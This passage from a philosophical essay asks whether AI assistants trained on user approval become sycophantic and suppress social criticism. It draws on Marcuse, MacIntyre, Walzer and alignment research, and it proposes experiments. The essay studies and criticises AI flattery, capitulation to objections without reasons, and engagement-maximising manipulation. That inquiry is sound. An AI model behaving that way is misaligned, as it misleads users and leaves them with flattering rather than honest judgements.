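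Eisikovits and Turner argue that sycophancy also harms people psychologically. Someone who hears constant praise starts to wonder whether their jokes are actually funny, and loses sight of their own weaknesses. They take from Aristotle the idea that the best friendship rests on trust and equality. A sycophant offers neither, because he doesn't tell the truth and puts himself below the person he flatters. Talking to one also teaches bad habits for dealing with people, who disagree with each other and are sometimes boring.

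Marcuse would have found much of this familiar. He thought that people's satisfaction with something was a poor guide to whether it was good for them, and that comfort could make them dependent on whatever provided it. Du and colleagues similarly warn that people who rely on an assistant's reassurance may become less able to manage their emotions without it. Marcuse and the critics of flattering assistants also both value the friction that a pleasing product removes. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, a researcher named Perry says that "we learn from" friction with other people.

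But friction can also teach people to conform. According to Scientific American, it is part of how people fit into their social world. Madame Bovary met plenty of friction in Yonville, and Marcuse valued her story because she did not fit in. A worker whose colleagues laugh at her for mentioning a union gets honest feedback, and she may well learn to keep quiet. For a critical theorist, the value of friction depends on whether it makes people question the rules or merely learn them.

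Eisikovits and Turner's political example has a similar limitation. They argue that liberal democracies have succeeded partly because officials and citizens could identify the truth, share it and act on it. They cite the historian Victor Davis Hanson, who credited some of the Allies' success in the Second World War to how quickly they corrected faults in their strategic bombing. Junior officers could tell their superiors what was going wrong. This is a good argument for candour, and a clear case of instrumental reason, since the officers' honesty made the bombing more effective. Their honesty did not require anyone to ask whether bombing cities was right. An officer who asked that would also have needed candour, but for a different purpose.

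The two critiques also locate the fault in different places. Du and colleagues deliberately focus on the individual user. Eisikovits and Turner include political harm, but they see flattery as damaging liberal democracy, whereas Marcuse thought that affluent democracies themselves used satisfaction to contain opposition. They accordingly recommend training models on principles instead of user preferences, publishing audits of sycophancy, teaching AI literacy and letting courts hold companies liable. All of these could improve an assistant without changing who owns it or what it is for.

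Bentley University's *Philosophy Research Colloquium*, which announces a talk by Turner, describes his view that sycophancy is a "uniquely intractable problem", rooted in the human bias towards validation. This explanation is also structural, but it locates the cause in human psychology rather than the economy. If Turner is right, an assistant that a public library trained on its readers' ratings would flatter them too. This counts against the emphasis on commerce in premise 5 of the absorption thesis.

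Turner also uses Aristotle's distinction between the obsequious person, who tries to please everyone, and the flatterer, who wants something in return. An assistant gains nothing by pleasing a user, but the company selling it may gain a subscription. A critical theorist would therefore look for the flatterer in the company and wouldn't expect to find one by auditing the assistant's manners.

### Necessary or sufficient?

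An assistant that never flatters is not necessarily a social critic. It can give the first user accurate figures about inheritance, stick to them under pressure and treat both sides of every quarrel alike, without ever asking whether the rules of inheritance are fair. To be a critic, it must also be willing to ask what justifies an institution, even when the user hasn't asked, and to judge the answer.

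Whether an assistant must be free of flattery to be a social critic depends on how much freedom one demands. A sycophantic assistant can criticize, as its reply to the second user shows, and some of its criticisms will be true. But if it would reverse its verdict on landlords for a user who was one, it has not judged landlords. Social criticism therefore requires an assistant to judge an institution independently of the user's opinion of it.

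An assistant does not have to avoid all flattery to be a social critic. Voltaire flattered Catherine the Great shamelessly in his letters and still campaigned against religious persecution and judicial cruelty. Something similar seems possible for language models. Ye and colleagues report an experiment by Vennemeyer and others, who found that models represent sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise separately, and that researchers can increase or reduce either one without changing the other. An assistant could therefore flatter a landlord about his poems and still tell him that his rents are unjust.

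## Does an assistant that writes radical criticism on request disprove the thesis?

Anyone can ask ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for an essay in the style of Marcuse arguing that AI assistants pacify their users, and get a competent one in under a minute. A user who finds it too mild can get a fiercer version by asking. This appears to refute the absorption thesis, because we would not expect a product that weakens social criticism to produce it on request, especially criticism of itself.

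The thesis is about training for user satisfaction, and a user who asks for a radical essay is pleased to get one. The essay refutes only a crude version of the thesis, in which training leaves an assistant unable to criticise society. The formula for preference training applies to each request separately. Suppose raters prefer answers containing social criticism 60% of the time when the user has asked for it, and prefer answers without it 60% of the time when the user has asked for help with sleeping. A model that initially included criticism half the time in both cases, and was trained as heavily as in the earlier worked example, would include it in about 98% of the essays and about 2% of the answers on sleep. People who accept the thesis should therefore expect the essay as confidently as people who reject it, so the essay can't settle the argument between them.

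### Criticism as proof of freedom

Marcuse faced a similar counterexample in the freedom of speech that American radicals enjoyed. In *Repressive Tolerance* (1965), he argued that a society can permit criticism because the criticism changes nothing, and that the permission then serves as proof of freedom. His examples were voting, writing to senators and demonstrating peacefully. In his view, people who do these things strengthen the administration by testifying to the existence of democratic liberties that no longer have much effect on it. Small radical groups could speak and assemble freely but would stay "harmless and helpless", because the majority was getting more and more of what it needed.

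Marcuse explained this partly by how the media presented criticism. He wrote that a magazine that prints a hostile report on the FBI beside a favourable one is honestly objective, but readers will probably believe the favourable one because they already think well of the FBI. A newsreader who describes the torture and murder of civil rights workers in the voice he uses for the stock market is "being calm where one should be enraged". Official language can also neutralise an objection by redefining its terms, so that someone who complains that the government is preparing for war is told that preparing for war is working for peace. In a 1968 postscript, Marcuse added that the Left could not afford equal access to the mass media.

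The point about tone applies well to assistants, which will denounce their own makers and then plan a birthday party just as willingly. The point about money fits poorly, because a tenants' group that could never have paid a writer can now get a leaflet in five languages for almost nothing. Readers are still scarce, though, and most radical essays written on request probably have only one. Marcuse complained that the fashion for self-actualisation gave people the satisfactions of a private rebellion in place of political opposition. His complaint would apply to a man who asks for a blistering attack on his landlord and does nothing more than enjoy it, but not to one who reads it aloud at a tenants' meeting.

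Marcuse wrote that free speech and assembly remain a precondition of real opposition, provided that people keep trying to get beyond the limits on them. On his view, then, an assistant that refused to write the essay would be worse than one that wrote it. His remedy was to withdraw tolerance from movements of the Right, and he admitted that this presupposed the radical goal it was meant to achieve. A reader can reject the remedy and still accept that permitted criticism sometimes achieves nothing.

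### Writing, volunteering and persisting

Suppose a delivery app closes a courier's account after one customer complains, and sends him only a form letter. His assistant might have any of three capacities for social criticism:

- **Writing it on request.** He asks for an article on how such apps mistreat couriers, and the assistant produces one.
- **Raising it unasked when it is relevant.** He asks only for help with his appeal. The assistant drafts the appeal and adds that a company should not be able to end someone's income without a hearing, and that other couriers may have had the same letter.
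- **Holding to it when the user objects.** He replies that the company has to get rid of bad couriers. The assistant agrees, but says that this doesn't justify refusing to tell him what he did.

Writing criticism on request is least helpful to the people who most need it, because a courier who asks for the article has already thought of the complaint. The assistant also doesn't have to judge the company to write the article, since it would write the company's defence just as readily. Still, a courier who is already organising his colleagues could make good use of the article, which is a gain for people who have a cause but no money.

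Premise 3 is about unrequested criticism, which a company's rules on political neutrality may discourage even where users would not mind hearing it. Persistence matters too, because an assistant that withdraws its remark at the first objection may leave the courier more convinced that the delivery company was right. But if he answers that he had three warnings and a phone call, the assistant should take the criticism back.

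### Silence and speech as the same evidence

People who use Marcuse's answer risk making the thesis impossible to disprove with anything an assistant writes. They can say that an assistant has silenced criticism if it never criticises society, and absorbed criticism if it does.

By the rules of probability, if an assistant leaving out a criticism counts as evidence for the thesis, then an assistant making that criticism must count as evidence against it. Suppose a reader gives the thesis a 50% chance of being true. She thinks an assistant will leave out a relevant criticism 80% of the time if the thesis is true and 40% of the time if it is false. Seeing an omission should raise her confidence in the thesis to 67%, and seeing the assistant make the criticism should lower it to 25%. She should expect an omission 60% of the time, so her average confidence afterwards is 0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 25%,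 or 50%. That average always equals the starting confidence, whatever numbers she chooses.

In an October 1969 article in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued against Marcuse that a rational person states a belief in a way that makes clear what evidence would count against it. He reused passages from the article in *Herbert Marcuse: An Exposition and a Polemic* (1970). He drew this lesson partly from the history of the Soviet state, which had protected Marxism from refutation and, in his view, turned it into an irrational doctrine. He also criticized Marcuse's claim in *An Essay on Liberation* (1969) that an established morality shapes how the human organism itself responds to the world. MacIntyre noted that Marcuse disavowed any scientific basis for such speculation but still asserted it dogmatically.

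*Repressive Tolerance* contains an example of the fault. Marcuse says that non-violence does not normally do the strong much harm, and then asks whether India is an exception. He answers that passive resistance on such a scale "ceases to be non-violent", so a case that seemed to show peaceful protest working no longer counts as peaceful protest. He could have dealt with the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. Peaceful marches in Alabama helped to bring it about in 1965, the year the essay appeared. Marcuse expected that any improvement short of subversion would probably go in the direction chosen by the interests that control society. Alabama's officials fought the Act hard, but he might have replied that national business interests could accept it.

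Later theorists made the thesis even harder to disprove. In *Marcuse's "One-Dimensionality"* (1988), Agger describes Paul Piccone's idea of "artificial negativity", that an overorganised system stagnates and has to create its own opposition to stay inventive. This could explain why a company would want an assistant that attacks its customers' plans, since customers pay for advice that finds the weak points. But if the system creates opposition whenever it is missing, we can't test the thesis by checking whether opposition exists. Piccone's idea is more useful as practical advice. He thought critics could exploit such openings, because the bright people a corporation recruits for their originality might use that originality against it.

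### How did Marcuse escape?

MacIntyre's other objection is that Marcuse owes an explanation of how he escaped the conformity he describes, and of who he thought would understand his books. According to The New York Review of Books, Marcuse held that advanced societies had moulded people until even their needs were conformist, "except for a minority, which includes Marcuse". *Modern Society*, MacIntyre's earlier review of *One-Dimensional Man* in Dissent, opens by calling the book's pessimism "so profound that it is contradicted by the act of writing it".

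Marcuse had a partial reply. In *Repressive Tolerance* he exempted "enclaves" such as the intelligentsia from the general closing of language, so his theory allowed that some people could still think critically. The reply makes him consistent, but it also turns the theory into a claim about how many people escape. It leaves open whether escaping takes a German philosophical education or only reading a popular book.

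For a while, the paperback of *One-Dimensional Man* seemed to disprove its own thesis that society can absorb criticism. Students for a Democratic Society, the best-known organisation of the American New Left, put the book on its political education curriculum in 1966, according to Jacobin's *What Herbert Marcuse Got Right — and Wrong*, and students in Berlin carried a banner reading "Marx, Mao, Marcuse!" In 1968 Dissent's *One-Dimensional Pessimism* described community organisers who had adopted the book as their theory although it could be incompatible with their practice. If people believe society can absorb whatever a neighbourhood does, it is hard to see why they would organise one.

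Many of these readers were also comfortable. MacIntyre mocked the students for producing "the first parent-financed revolts", but their comfort is a problem for anyone who thinks that satisfaction prevents revolt. The movement failed to reach its radical goals, as the retrospective *Repressive Tolerance* (2024) notes, and a follower of Marcuse could call that absorption. Even so, many people to whom an affluent society had given nearly everything read a criticism of it and acted, which is more than "harmless and helpless" suggests.

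MacIntyre's polemic has its own excesses. The blog essay *Marcusean Dialectics on the Ontology of a False Condition* (2022), which defends Marcuse, quotes the book's claim that "almost all of Marcuse's key positions are false". It also quotes Douglas Kellner's 1984 study of Marcuse, which called the book an attempted hatchet job whose valid criticisms, if it had any, were lost in hyperbole. Kellner may be right about the tone and much of the exposition, but the demand that a theory's defenders say what would refute it does not depend on either.

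Marcuse was more cautious than this quarrel suggests. In the introduction to *One-Dimensional Man*, he said the book would vacillate between two contradictory hypotheses: that advanced industrial society can contain fundamental change for the foreseeable future, and that forces exist which may break this containment and "explode the society". He thought containment was dominant but saw no clear answer. This is honest about his uncertainty but has little value as a prediction, because the two hypotheses together cover every outcome and "the foreseeable future" has no date.

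In the same introduction, Marcuse asks whether the absence of any group likely to change society refutes his theory. He says it doesn't, because a society may be no less irrational or reprehensible when most people accept it. He is right about the moral judgement, since slavery would be wrong even in a country where nobody objected to it. But the absorption thesis also includes a causal claim, that a certain kind of training has certain effects, which evidence could refute. Marcuse required critics to show "on empirical grounds" that a society could make better use of its resources. It is fair to hold claims about what assistants do to the same standard.

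### A thesis that can fail

The causal part of the thesis can be restated as two claims. The first is that preference training makes an assistant less likely to raise relevant social criticism unasked, and more likely to drop it when a user objects without giving a reason. The second is that people who rely on such an assistant do less about problems they share with others than similar people who have no assistant. These claims leave out premise 5, that no change within a commercial product could help. That premise needs separate evidence about what companies can sell.

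The best test of the first sentence compares a model that has learned from examples of good answers with the same model after preference training. An entirely untuned model would be a poor baseline because it often doesn't respond as an assistant. Researchers would have to decide beforehand which requests have a relevant, well-founded criticism. Otherwise, a model that ended every reply with a denunciation would score highest. They would also have to choose how small a difference to treat as equal, because no experiment can show that two rates are exactly equal. If both versions raised such criticism in 30% of answers, about 1,400 independent answers from each would give an 80% chance of showing that any difference was under five percentage points.

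To test whether a model stands by its criticism for good reason, the user would sometimes answer each criticism with a bare complaint, such as "that's just politics", and sometimes with a fact that undermines it. A model that withdrew the criticism 80% of the time in response to the fact and 10% of the time in response to the complaint would be responding to reasons. A model with rates of 80% and 75% would mostly be giving way to any objection, and one with rates of 10% and 10% would usually be keeping its criticism even when the facts undermined it.

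Each observation in the table would count against some part of the thesis. No experiment has directly tested for any of them, although earlier ones come close for several.

| Observation that would count against the thesis | Nearest evidence so far |
|---|---|
| After preference training, a model raises relevant social criticism unasked as often as before. | Peter and colleagues compared untuned and finished models, but asked them for solutions to social problems. Results on poverty were mixed. |
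| A model keeps a sound criticism of an institution after bare complaints and drops it for good reasons. | Tang and colleagues tested resistance to false facts and stereotypes, but not whether assistants keep a criticism of an institution. |
| Users rate an assistant no lower when it criticises their employer or landlord. | Naveed and Fain's objective assistant got lower ratings, but for conversations in which it challenged users' own reasoning. |
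| People who rely on assistants act with others over shared problems as often as similar people without one. | Ibrahim and colleagues followed users for three weeks, but asked about friends, habits and advice. |
| People act on social criticism that an assistant has written or raised. | Costello and colleagues found that arguments from a model changed beliefs for at least two months. They did not study political action. |

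The observation about ratings concerns why training would suppress criticism, so the thesis could survive it if some other part of preference training also suppressed criticism. The last observation would challenge Marcuse's answer to the counterexample. If couriers read an assistant's criticism of their app and then jointly demanded hearings, permitted criticism would have changed something.

Researchers would have to say in advance what counts as a change. Suppose the couriers win a rule that nobody loses an account without an explanation and a chance to reply. The app and the economy it belongs to survive, so a strict follower of Marcuse might dismiss the rule as an improvement within the system. But if only the end of the system counts as a change, no study of assistants could bear on the thesis. The couriers' rule would, however, count against the restated thesis.

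## Who can judge that satisfied users want the wrong things?

Suppose a study found that couriers with an agreeable assistant complain to it, feel better and organise less than couriers without one. That would support the causal part of the absorption thesis, but it wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong. The couriers might say they prefer a quiet evening to a meeting. A critic who calls this a loss for them needs to distinguish what people like from what is good for them, and needs some way to tell when the two differ.

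### True and false needs

Marcuse described such a gap in the first chapter of *One-Dimensional Man*. He defined false needs as those "superimposed upon the individual by particular social interests in his repression", which perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice. He included most needs to relax, have fun, buy what the advertisements recommend, and love and hate what others love and hate. Satisfying them may be very pleasant, but he called the result "euphoria in unhappiness" because the pleasure keeps people from seeing what is wrong with their society and how they might change it. He held that only vital needs, for food, clothing and housing at the level a culture can provide, have an unqualified claim to satisfaction.

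The definition depends on both where a need comes from and what it does. Toothpaste advertisers taught many people to want clean teeth, but that need perpetuates nobody's misery, so it isn't false. The definition is therefore more careful than the usual complaint about advertising, but also harder to apply to AI assistants. The habit of taking every worry to an assistant is a better candidate for a false need than the desire for agreement, which people had long before any company sold it. A company can encourage the habit and profit from it, but it wants subscriptions, not anyone's repression. To call the habit a false need, a critic must treat any commercial interest with a repressive effect as an interest in repression, and then show that the effect exists.

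Marcuse judged needs against the best possible development of all individuals, given the best use of available resources. He pointed out that resources are calculable. That helps with hunger, because anyone can compare a country's harvest with the number of people who go without food, but no one can calculate whether spending the evening at a meeting would develop the courier more than watching a film.

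### Is the argument circular?

Marcuse asked what tribunal could claim the authority to decide which needs are true. He answered that individuals must decide for themselves, but only "in the last analysis", when they are free to give their own answer. While others indoctrinate and manipulate them, their answer is not their own. Yet he held that no tribunal could justly decide for them in the meantime, and he called any that tried reprehensible. He left open how such effectively dominated people could create the conditions of their own freedom.

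Marcuse's argument looks circular. He can't accept a courier's claim to be content until he knows that the courier is free. But if the sign of freedom is that the courier has given up his false needs, somebody must already know which needs are false. A courier would then count as free if he was discontented and manipulated if he was content, whatever had happened to him.

Independent evidence of manipulation would avoid the circularity, because an investigator could use it to test a user's preference without already knowing her true needs. Suppose a company tries ten ways of ending a conversation and keeps the one that brings most people back the next day. A woman now opens the app every morning. An investigator shows her the company's records and gives her a month with a version that stops when she has finished. If she then asks for the old version, that is good evidence that the preference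 is her own. If she is relieved to be rid of it, the company was working against her by her own judgement.

On this reading, Marcuse has a defensible view of manipulated preferences. A person's answer deserves less weight if someone with a stake in it produced it in ways she didn't know about, and more weight once she has the facts and has tried an alternative. Freedom becomes a matter of degree, so her answer can count for something before she is fully free.

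But Marcuse also claimed that manipulation reached people's instincts and began long before they turned on a radio. If so, the woman's request for the old version may only show how deep the manipulation goes, and no period without that version would count in her favour. This stronger claim is circular, because no answer she could give in her present society would show that she is content and free.

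### Ratings and considered values

Some AI researchers find a similar gap without relying on a theory of repression. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the "preferentist" approach, which assumes that people's preferences adequately represent their values and that AI should aim to satisfy those preferences. The approach is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values and rely on preferences instead.

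One of their objections concerns what a rating measures. Raters in preference training usually judge whether an answer is, for example, helpful or truthful, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a judgement of goodness of a kind. Someone who hates horror films can still recognise a good one. Similarly, a rater who picks the better advice on sleeping after night shifts has not judged whether a nurse's life goes better with an adviser that never mentions her hospital. So there is a gap between ratings and values even if nobody has manipulated anyone.

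People also come to want what their circumstances allow, a point Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take from the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. A courier who has never had sick pay may stop wishing for it. Marcuse would have recognised his contentment, but on this account nobody had to instil it. Julia Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that people may also choose against their values because they have few options or are trading one value for another. She cites experiments in which about half the participants chose in ways that violate standard models of rational preference.

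One obvious repair is to aim at informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if she knew more and had thought longer. This would help the courier if he doesn't know that a rival firm offers sick pay. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this approach fails when someone's values really change, because the new preferences may be no better or worse informed than the old ones. They cite oppressive and addictive environments as causes of such change, and concede that there is no obvious way to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through the interaction itself, which makes the problem more pressing for assistants. A system that satisfies its users may therefore have respected their choices or shaped them, and no one can tell which from their satisfaction alone.

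This route also raises the question of who decides. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that AI systems should follow standards appropriate to their roles, negotiated by the people affected. They suggest that a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants, leaves hard choices to her, respects her values as they develop, and considers other people's interests. They still treat preferences as useful evidence of what people value, but no longer as the target.

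### What a designer may do

The role-based answer allows a designer to train an assistant to be honest even when raters like flattery, because honesty is part of the job. An accountant can refuse to inflate a client's profits without claiming that the client has false needs. But this answer does not allow the designer to decide that the courier should go to the meeting.

The case is harder when a person's values conflict with her immediate requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say the values can take priority, which requires the assistant to know what they are. In OpenAI's example of the resignation letter, the model paused because the user was saving for a home, a goal the user already had. Pausing because the model had guessed at a deeper wish for security would be much less justified.

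The designer also has to decide whose judgement counts. Suppose 95 of 100 raters have never faced eviction and prefer a breezy answer about it, while the five who have been evicted find it insulting. A reward model fitted to those choices would favour the breezy answer by ln 19, or about 2.9, roughly seven times the gap in the earlier worked example. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from among the people most exposed to a harm, partly because they tend to know more about it. This is a modest way to correct popular taste, since it replaces one group of ordinary people with a better-informed one. But Li warns that such participatory methods burden the communities concerned with explaining their values, and may favour those with the institutions to do it.

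*Position* (2026), a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, would give designers more authority. It argues that even coherent and legitimate preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction, so AI should not follow them in aggregate. It proposes minimum standards, such as accuracy in place of flattery, and argues that these are not "alien", since people aspire to them when they reflect. Researchers could check that claim by asking people. The participants who passed over the agreeable assistant in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment lend it some support, but they chose after brief chats, without much reflection.

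Marcuse's theory leaves a designer surprisingly little room to act. Marcuse condemns far more of what people enjoy than Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do, but he also holds that no one may judge other people's needs, so a company could not use his theory to justify withholding "false" satisfactions. He had trouble keeping to that position. He later proposed withdrawing tolerance from the Right, which would have required someone to decide which movements belonged to it.

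### The charge of paternalism

A user who is told that her contentment is false cannot defend it, because her critics can treat anything she says in its favour as a symptom. She also knows things about her life that no theorist does. Perhaps her husband died in the spring, and twenty minutes of easy agreement from an assistant in the evening gets her to sleep. Colonial officials and asylum doctors were also sure they knew what other people really needed, and those people had good reason to fear them.

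A company is a particularly bad judge of whether its users want the wrong things. It sees only what they type, they cannot vote it out, and it has a financial stake in the answer. It might decide that long, comforting conversations are a false satisfaction because they are expensive to run, and that a business subscription meets a true need because it brings in money. When users complained that GPT-5 was cold, a company using Marcuse's terms could have replied that their complaints showed how badly they needed a colder model. A company can make this kind of mistake with everyone who uses its product, while a meddling friend makes it with one person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of "a tyranny of creator values" if one powerful system tried to optimise the preferences of all humanity. A widely used assistant could produce a milder form of it.

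This charge succeeds against a company that overrides what people want because it considers those wants false. It doesn't show that the company should simply give people whatever they rate highly. Training on approval is also a decision about what serves users, and the company usually makes it without asking them. It also isn't paternalistic to stop manipulating someone. If the company removes the hook from the end of a conversation, the woman can still come back every morning.

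Much social criticism avoids the charge of paternalism because it concerns harm to other people. Marcuse wanted to undo false needs for the sake of the satisfied person, but also for "all those whose misery is the price of his satisfaction". Suppose an assistant reassures a landlord that leaving damp in a flat is normal business. The landlord is pleased, but critics can object that his tenant's child has a cough without proving that his wish for reassurance is false. The contented courier is a less clear case. If he stays at home and the other couriers lose their campaign for fair hearings, they can tell him that he let them down without claiming to know his needs better than he does, though he may disagree.

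### Walzer's objection to Marcuse

Contempt for what people want also makes it harder to persuade them. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer criticised Marcuse on these grounds in *The Company of Critics* (1988), a study of 11 twentieth-century writers. Walzer admired "connected" critics, who belong to the society they criticise and appeal to values its members share. He thought Marcuse had cut himself off, and a review in the London Review of Books quotes his complaint that Marcuse "is not committed to a dialogue with ordinary Americans". In The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the argument, critics completely alienated from their societies will never touch their audience and so will fail to instruct it.

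The doctrine of false needs makes the problem worse. An ordinary critic who says a factory is unsafe has to listen when a worker replies that the guard rails are new. A critic who thinks manipulation produced the worker's wants and opinions has less reason to listen, and the worker can tell. Mirsky writes in *Connecting with Everyday Life* that Walzer also found evidence against Marcuse in Marcuse's habitual qualifiers, which together showed how unreal the one-dimensional man was.

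In *Social Criticism and Social Theory*, an essay based on a 1999 lecture, Walzer discusses an example from Horkheimer that closely resembles Marcuse's motorist. Horkheimer wrote that around 1900 a man crossed the street as he chose, listening for horses, but that now twenty or thirty pairs of eyes watch the traffic light and wait for orders. Walzer replies that the people waiting are often deep in conversation, perhaps about politics, and asks whether their obedience to the light matters. Horkheimer never checked whether it carried over into anything more important. Marcuse's motorist, too, might have been arguing about the election with his passenger. The same caution applies to AI assistants, since someone who accepts a chatbot's recipe without question may still be a fierce critic of his local council.

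Walzer concludes that a critic needs courage, compassion and "a good eye", meaning a readiness to see what is in front of him even when his theory says otherwise. Axel Honneth, a later critical theorist, answered that a critic needs a theory because some people suffer in ways they cannot yet express. Walzer distrusts this as a return to the idea of false consciousness, and thinks the critic should speak for people who already know they are oppressed. But people can be wronged without knowing it, like a woman whose male colleague secretly earns more for the same work. The critic can show her the figures and let her decide what she thinks. Honneth can therefore be right about hidden injuries without anyone having to declare her wants false.

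The sales of *One-Dimensional Man* also qualify Walzer's argument about persuasion. According to Dissent's *Refusing Marcuse*, the book sold over 100,000 copies in the United States in less than five years. Many people evidently don't mind reading that the public is deluded, perhaps because they each assume they are an exception. Still, these sales don't amount to the dialogue with ordinary Americans that Walzer had in mind.

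### Judging a society by its own principles

Much of Walzer's objection doesn't apply to the critical rationality that Marcuse described in 1941, because a critic who starts from principles people already profess can talk to them as equals. Marcuse's 1941 essay distinguishes a person's rational self-interest from his immediate self-interest, which reflects the standards of the prevailing order. But in the individualist tradition he describes, the person discovers the difference by thinking for himself. By 1964, Marcuse had much less confidence that people could do this.

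The London Review of Books objects that Walzer's loyalty to shared values would have limited critics in the slave-owning South to asking for kinder treatment of slaves. Abolition needed people who took seriously the universal claim that all men are created equal. That claim was also in the Declaration of Independence, so abolitionists could appeal to a principle that was both universal and American. The review adds that every modern society contains many different ideas that a critic can appeal to, so the 1941 approach depends less on official ideals than it first appears.

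An assistant cannot be a connected critic in Walzer's full sense, because it has no neighbours whose anger it must face and cannot observe daily life on the street. It also cannot act as Marcuse's later critic without becoming the tribunal he condemned. But it can follow his 1941 approach, which is to take a stated principle and a fact about what an institution does, and ask whether the two fit.

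The nurse's hospital changes her shifts at a day's notice. Suppose its website promises to put staff wellbeing first. An assistant could help with her sleep, mention the promise, and ask whether she thinks the hospital is keeping it. The assistant would not be claiming to know what she really needs. She might answer that her ward handles emergencies and everyone accepts the short notice, or that she likes the extra pay. The assistant would learn something new about the hospital from her answer, and this should change what it says next.

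The assistant still has some power over the nurse, because it chooses which principle to raise. The hospital also promises never to turn a patient away, and that may be why the shifts change. Mirsky quotes Walzer as saying that a critic should insist on "other, equally legitimate, hopes and aspirations" besides those a society already recognises. For an assistant, this means naming both the principle it used and the one that conflicts with it, so that the nurse can reject either.

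## Could a commercial assistant be made to challenge its users and its society?

An assistant that asks the nurse whether her hospital keeps its promises would not be hard to specify. Premise 5 of the absorption thesis, that no change within a commercial product can help, implies that a company could never sell such an assistant. If the premise is wrong, customers, employees or legislators could press companies to sell one.

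Premise 5 can mean that a company is unable to build a critical assistant, or that it could build one but would lose so many customers that it gave the product up. Evidence about training mostly concerns the first reading, and evidence about users the second.

### Marcuse, Habermas and Feenberg

By 1964 Marcuse held that domination extends itself "not only through technology but as technology". *On Fifty Years of One-Dimensional Man and a Critical Philosophy of Technology* (Cressman, 2014) explains that Marcuse had in mind a bargain in which workers gave up control over how they worked and got more things to buy. An assembly line builds this bargain into machinery because it sets the pace, and workers who took over the factory and kept the line would still have to keep up with it. But Marcuse also thought that a different society could build different machines, and that its engineers would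 treat freedom from toil as a technical goal, much as engineers now treat output per hour. He would probably have expected a company's repairs to make an assistant serve its existing purposes better, and would have looked for new purposes only in a society organised differently.

Habermas replied in the 1968 essay *Technology and Science as "Ideology"*. According to *Marcuse or Habermas* (Feenberg, 1996), he thought the hope for a new kind of technology was a romantic myth. For Habermas, technology is a project of the whole human species, which extends its body and mind with one device after another, and it always aims at success and control. He thought it was harmless in its own sphere, but that harm begins when technical and administrative methods replace the conversations in which people try to understand one another.

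On this view, an assistant that works out the nurse's budget needs no fixing, but one that replaces her conversations with the other nurses does harm, however frank it is. Making it a better critic might make matters worse, because she would need her colleagues less. The remedy is to limit what people use it for. In *Marcuse & Habermas* (1976), Ben Agger objected that Habermas's position leads to political reformism, which he considered un-Marxian. He may be right, but that doesn't show that Habermas was wrong about technology.

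Andrew Feenberg, an American philosopher who studied with Marcuse, combines the two positions. He agrees with Habermas that technology can spread too far and with Marcuse that its design can favour some people over others, though he drops Marcuse's demand for a new science. Efficiency, for example, is the ratio of output to input in any society, but somebody has to decide what counts as output and what as waste. A factory manager who counts only the return on capital can call a change efficient even if it makes the work more painful.

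Feenberg calls one kind of unfairness "formal bias". Unprejudiced examiners can administer a test fairly, but its language and examples can still favour one group. Studying the test alone would not reveal this bias, because it lies in the relation between the test and the people who take it. A chat window may have a similar bias. It answers each person separately about what they typed, so forty nurses with the same complaint get forty private answers, even though nobody at the company wanted to keep them apart.

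Feenberg thinks people can change such designs gradually, using existing technical principles, as environmentalists have done. He would expect some repairs to an assistant to work, depending on who is in a position to demand them. His view is the most useful of the three for testing premise 5, because it allows one repair to succeed where another fails.

### Training against flattery

Anthropic has tried to train sycophancy out of Claude's personal advice. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and selected those in which people wanted guidance about their own lives. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, hold its position, praise ideas only as much as they deserved and speak frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38%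 of those about spirituality, according to a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes.

Anthropic noticed that Claude tended to give way when people criticised its first assessment or supplied a lot of one-sided detail, so it invented requests for relationship advice to use in training. According to Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude*, Claude wrote two answers to each request, and another copy of Claude graded them by how closely they followed Anthropic's description of ideal behaviour. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and it also improved in areas the new training had not covered.

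This matters for premise 5 because the grades came from a written standard and not from users' approval. A company changed what its training rewards in a product that people were paying for. The evidence is limited because Anthropic both wrote the standard and measured the result, and the two versions of Opus presumably differed in other ways. The improvement also concerns Claude's judgement about the user, such as whether a man was right to stop speaking to his brother, so an assistant could pass all of the classifier's checks without expressing a view on any institution.

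The same method could reward social criticism. In the earlier example about sleep, raters slightly preferred answers without such criticism. That preference, a reward gap of 0.405, reduced criticism to about 2% of replies. If the company added a reward of 0.5 for relevant, well-founded criticism, the total reward would favour the critical reply by 0.095. With β = 0.1, the odds of criticism would be e^0.95, or about 2.6 to 1, so the model would include it in about 72% of replies.

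The company's ratings would suffer, because users would still prefer the uncritical reply in 60 comparisons out of 100. The company would also have to write down what makes a criticism of a hospital well founded, which is harder than describing good advice about a quarrel, and its own neutrality rules might conflict with such criticism. But none of these problems makes the assistant impossible to build. I think the arithmetic is a fairly good reason to reject premise 5 as a claim about what companies can build.

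### Blunter settings

Changing an assistant's instructions costs much less than retraining it. When Naveed and Fain instructed GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement, the share of its answers to the ELEPHANT questions that accepted the user's framing fell from 50.5% to 20.3%. The model's score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed. The instructions therefore changed the model's judgement as well as its tone, although most of the framings it questioned were about people's private lives.

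Besides rating the objective version lower for satisfaction and respect, users trusted it less, giving it an average of 3.73 out of 5 compared with 4.26 for the version without special instructions. Naveed and Fain also looked for a benefit that might make up for this. They had 198 people write two emails and then revise them with an assistant's feedback. One email was to a shop that had sent cheaper headphones than the customer ordered, and the other was to a property manager about noise from upstairs. People with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with nine for the uninstructed version, but their finished emails were no better.

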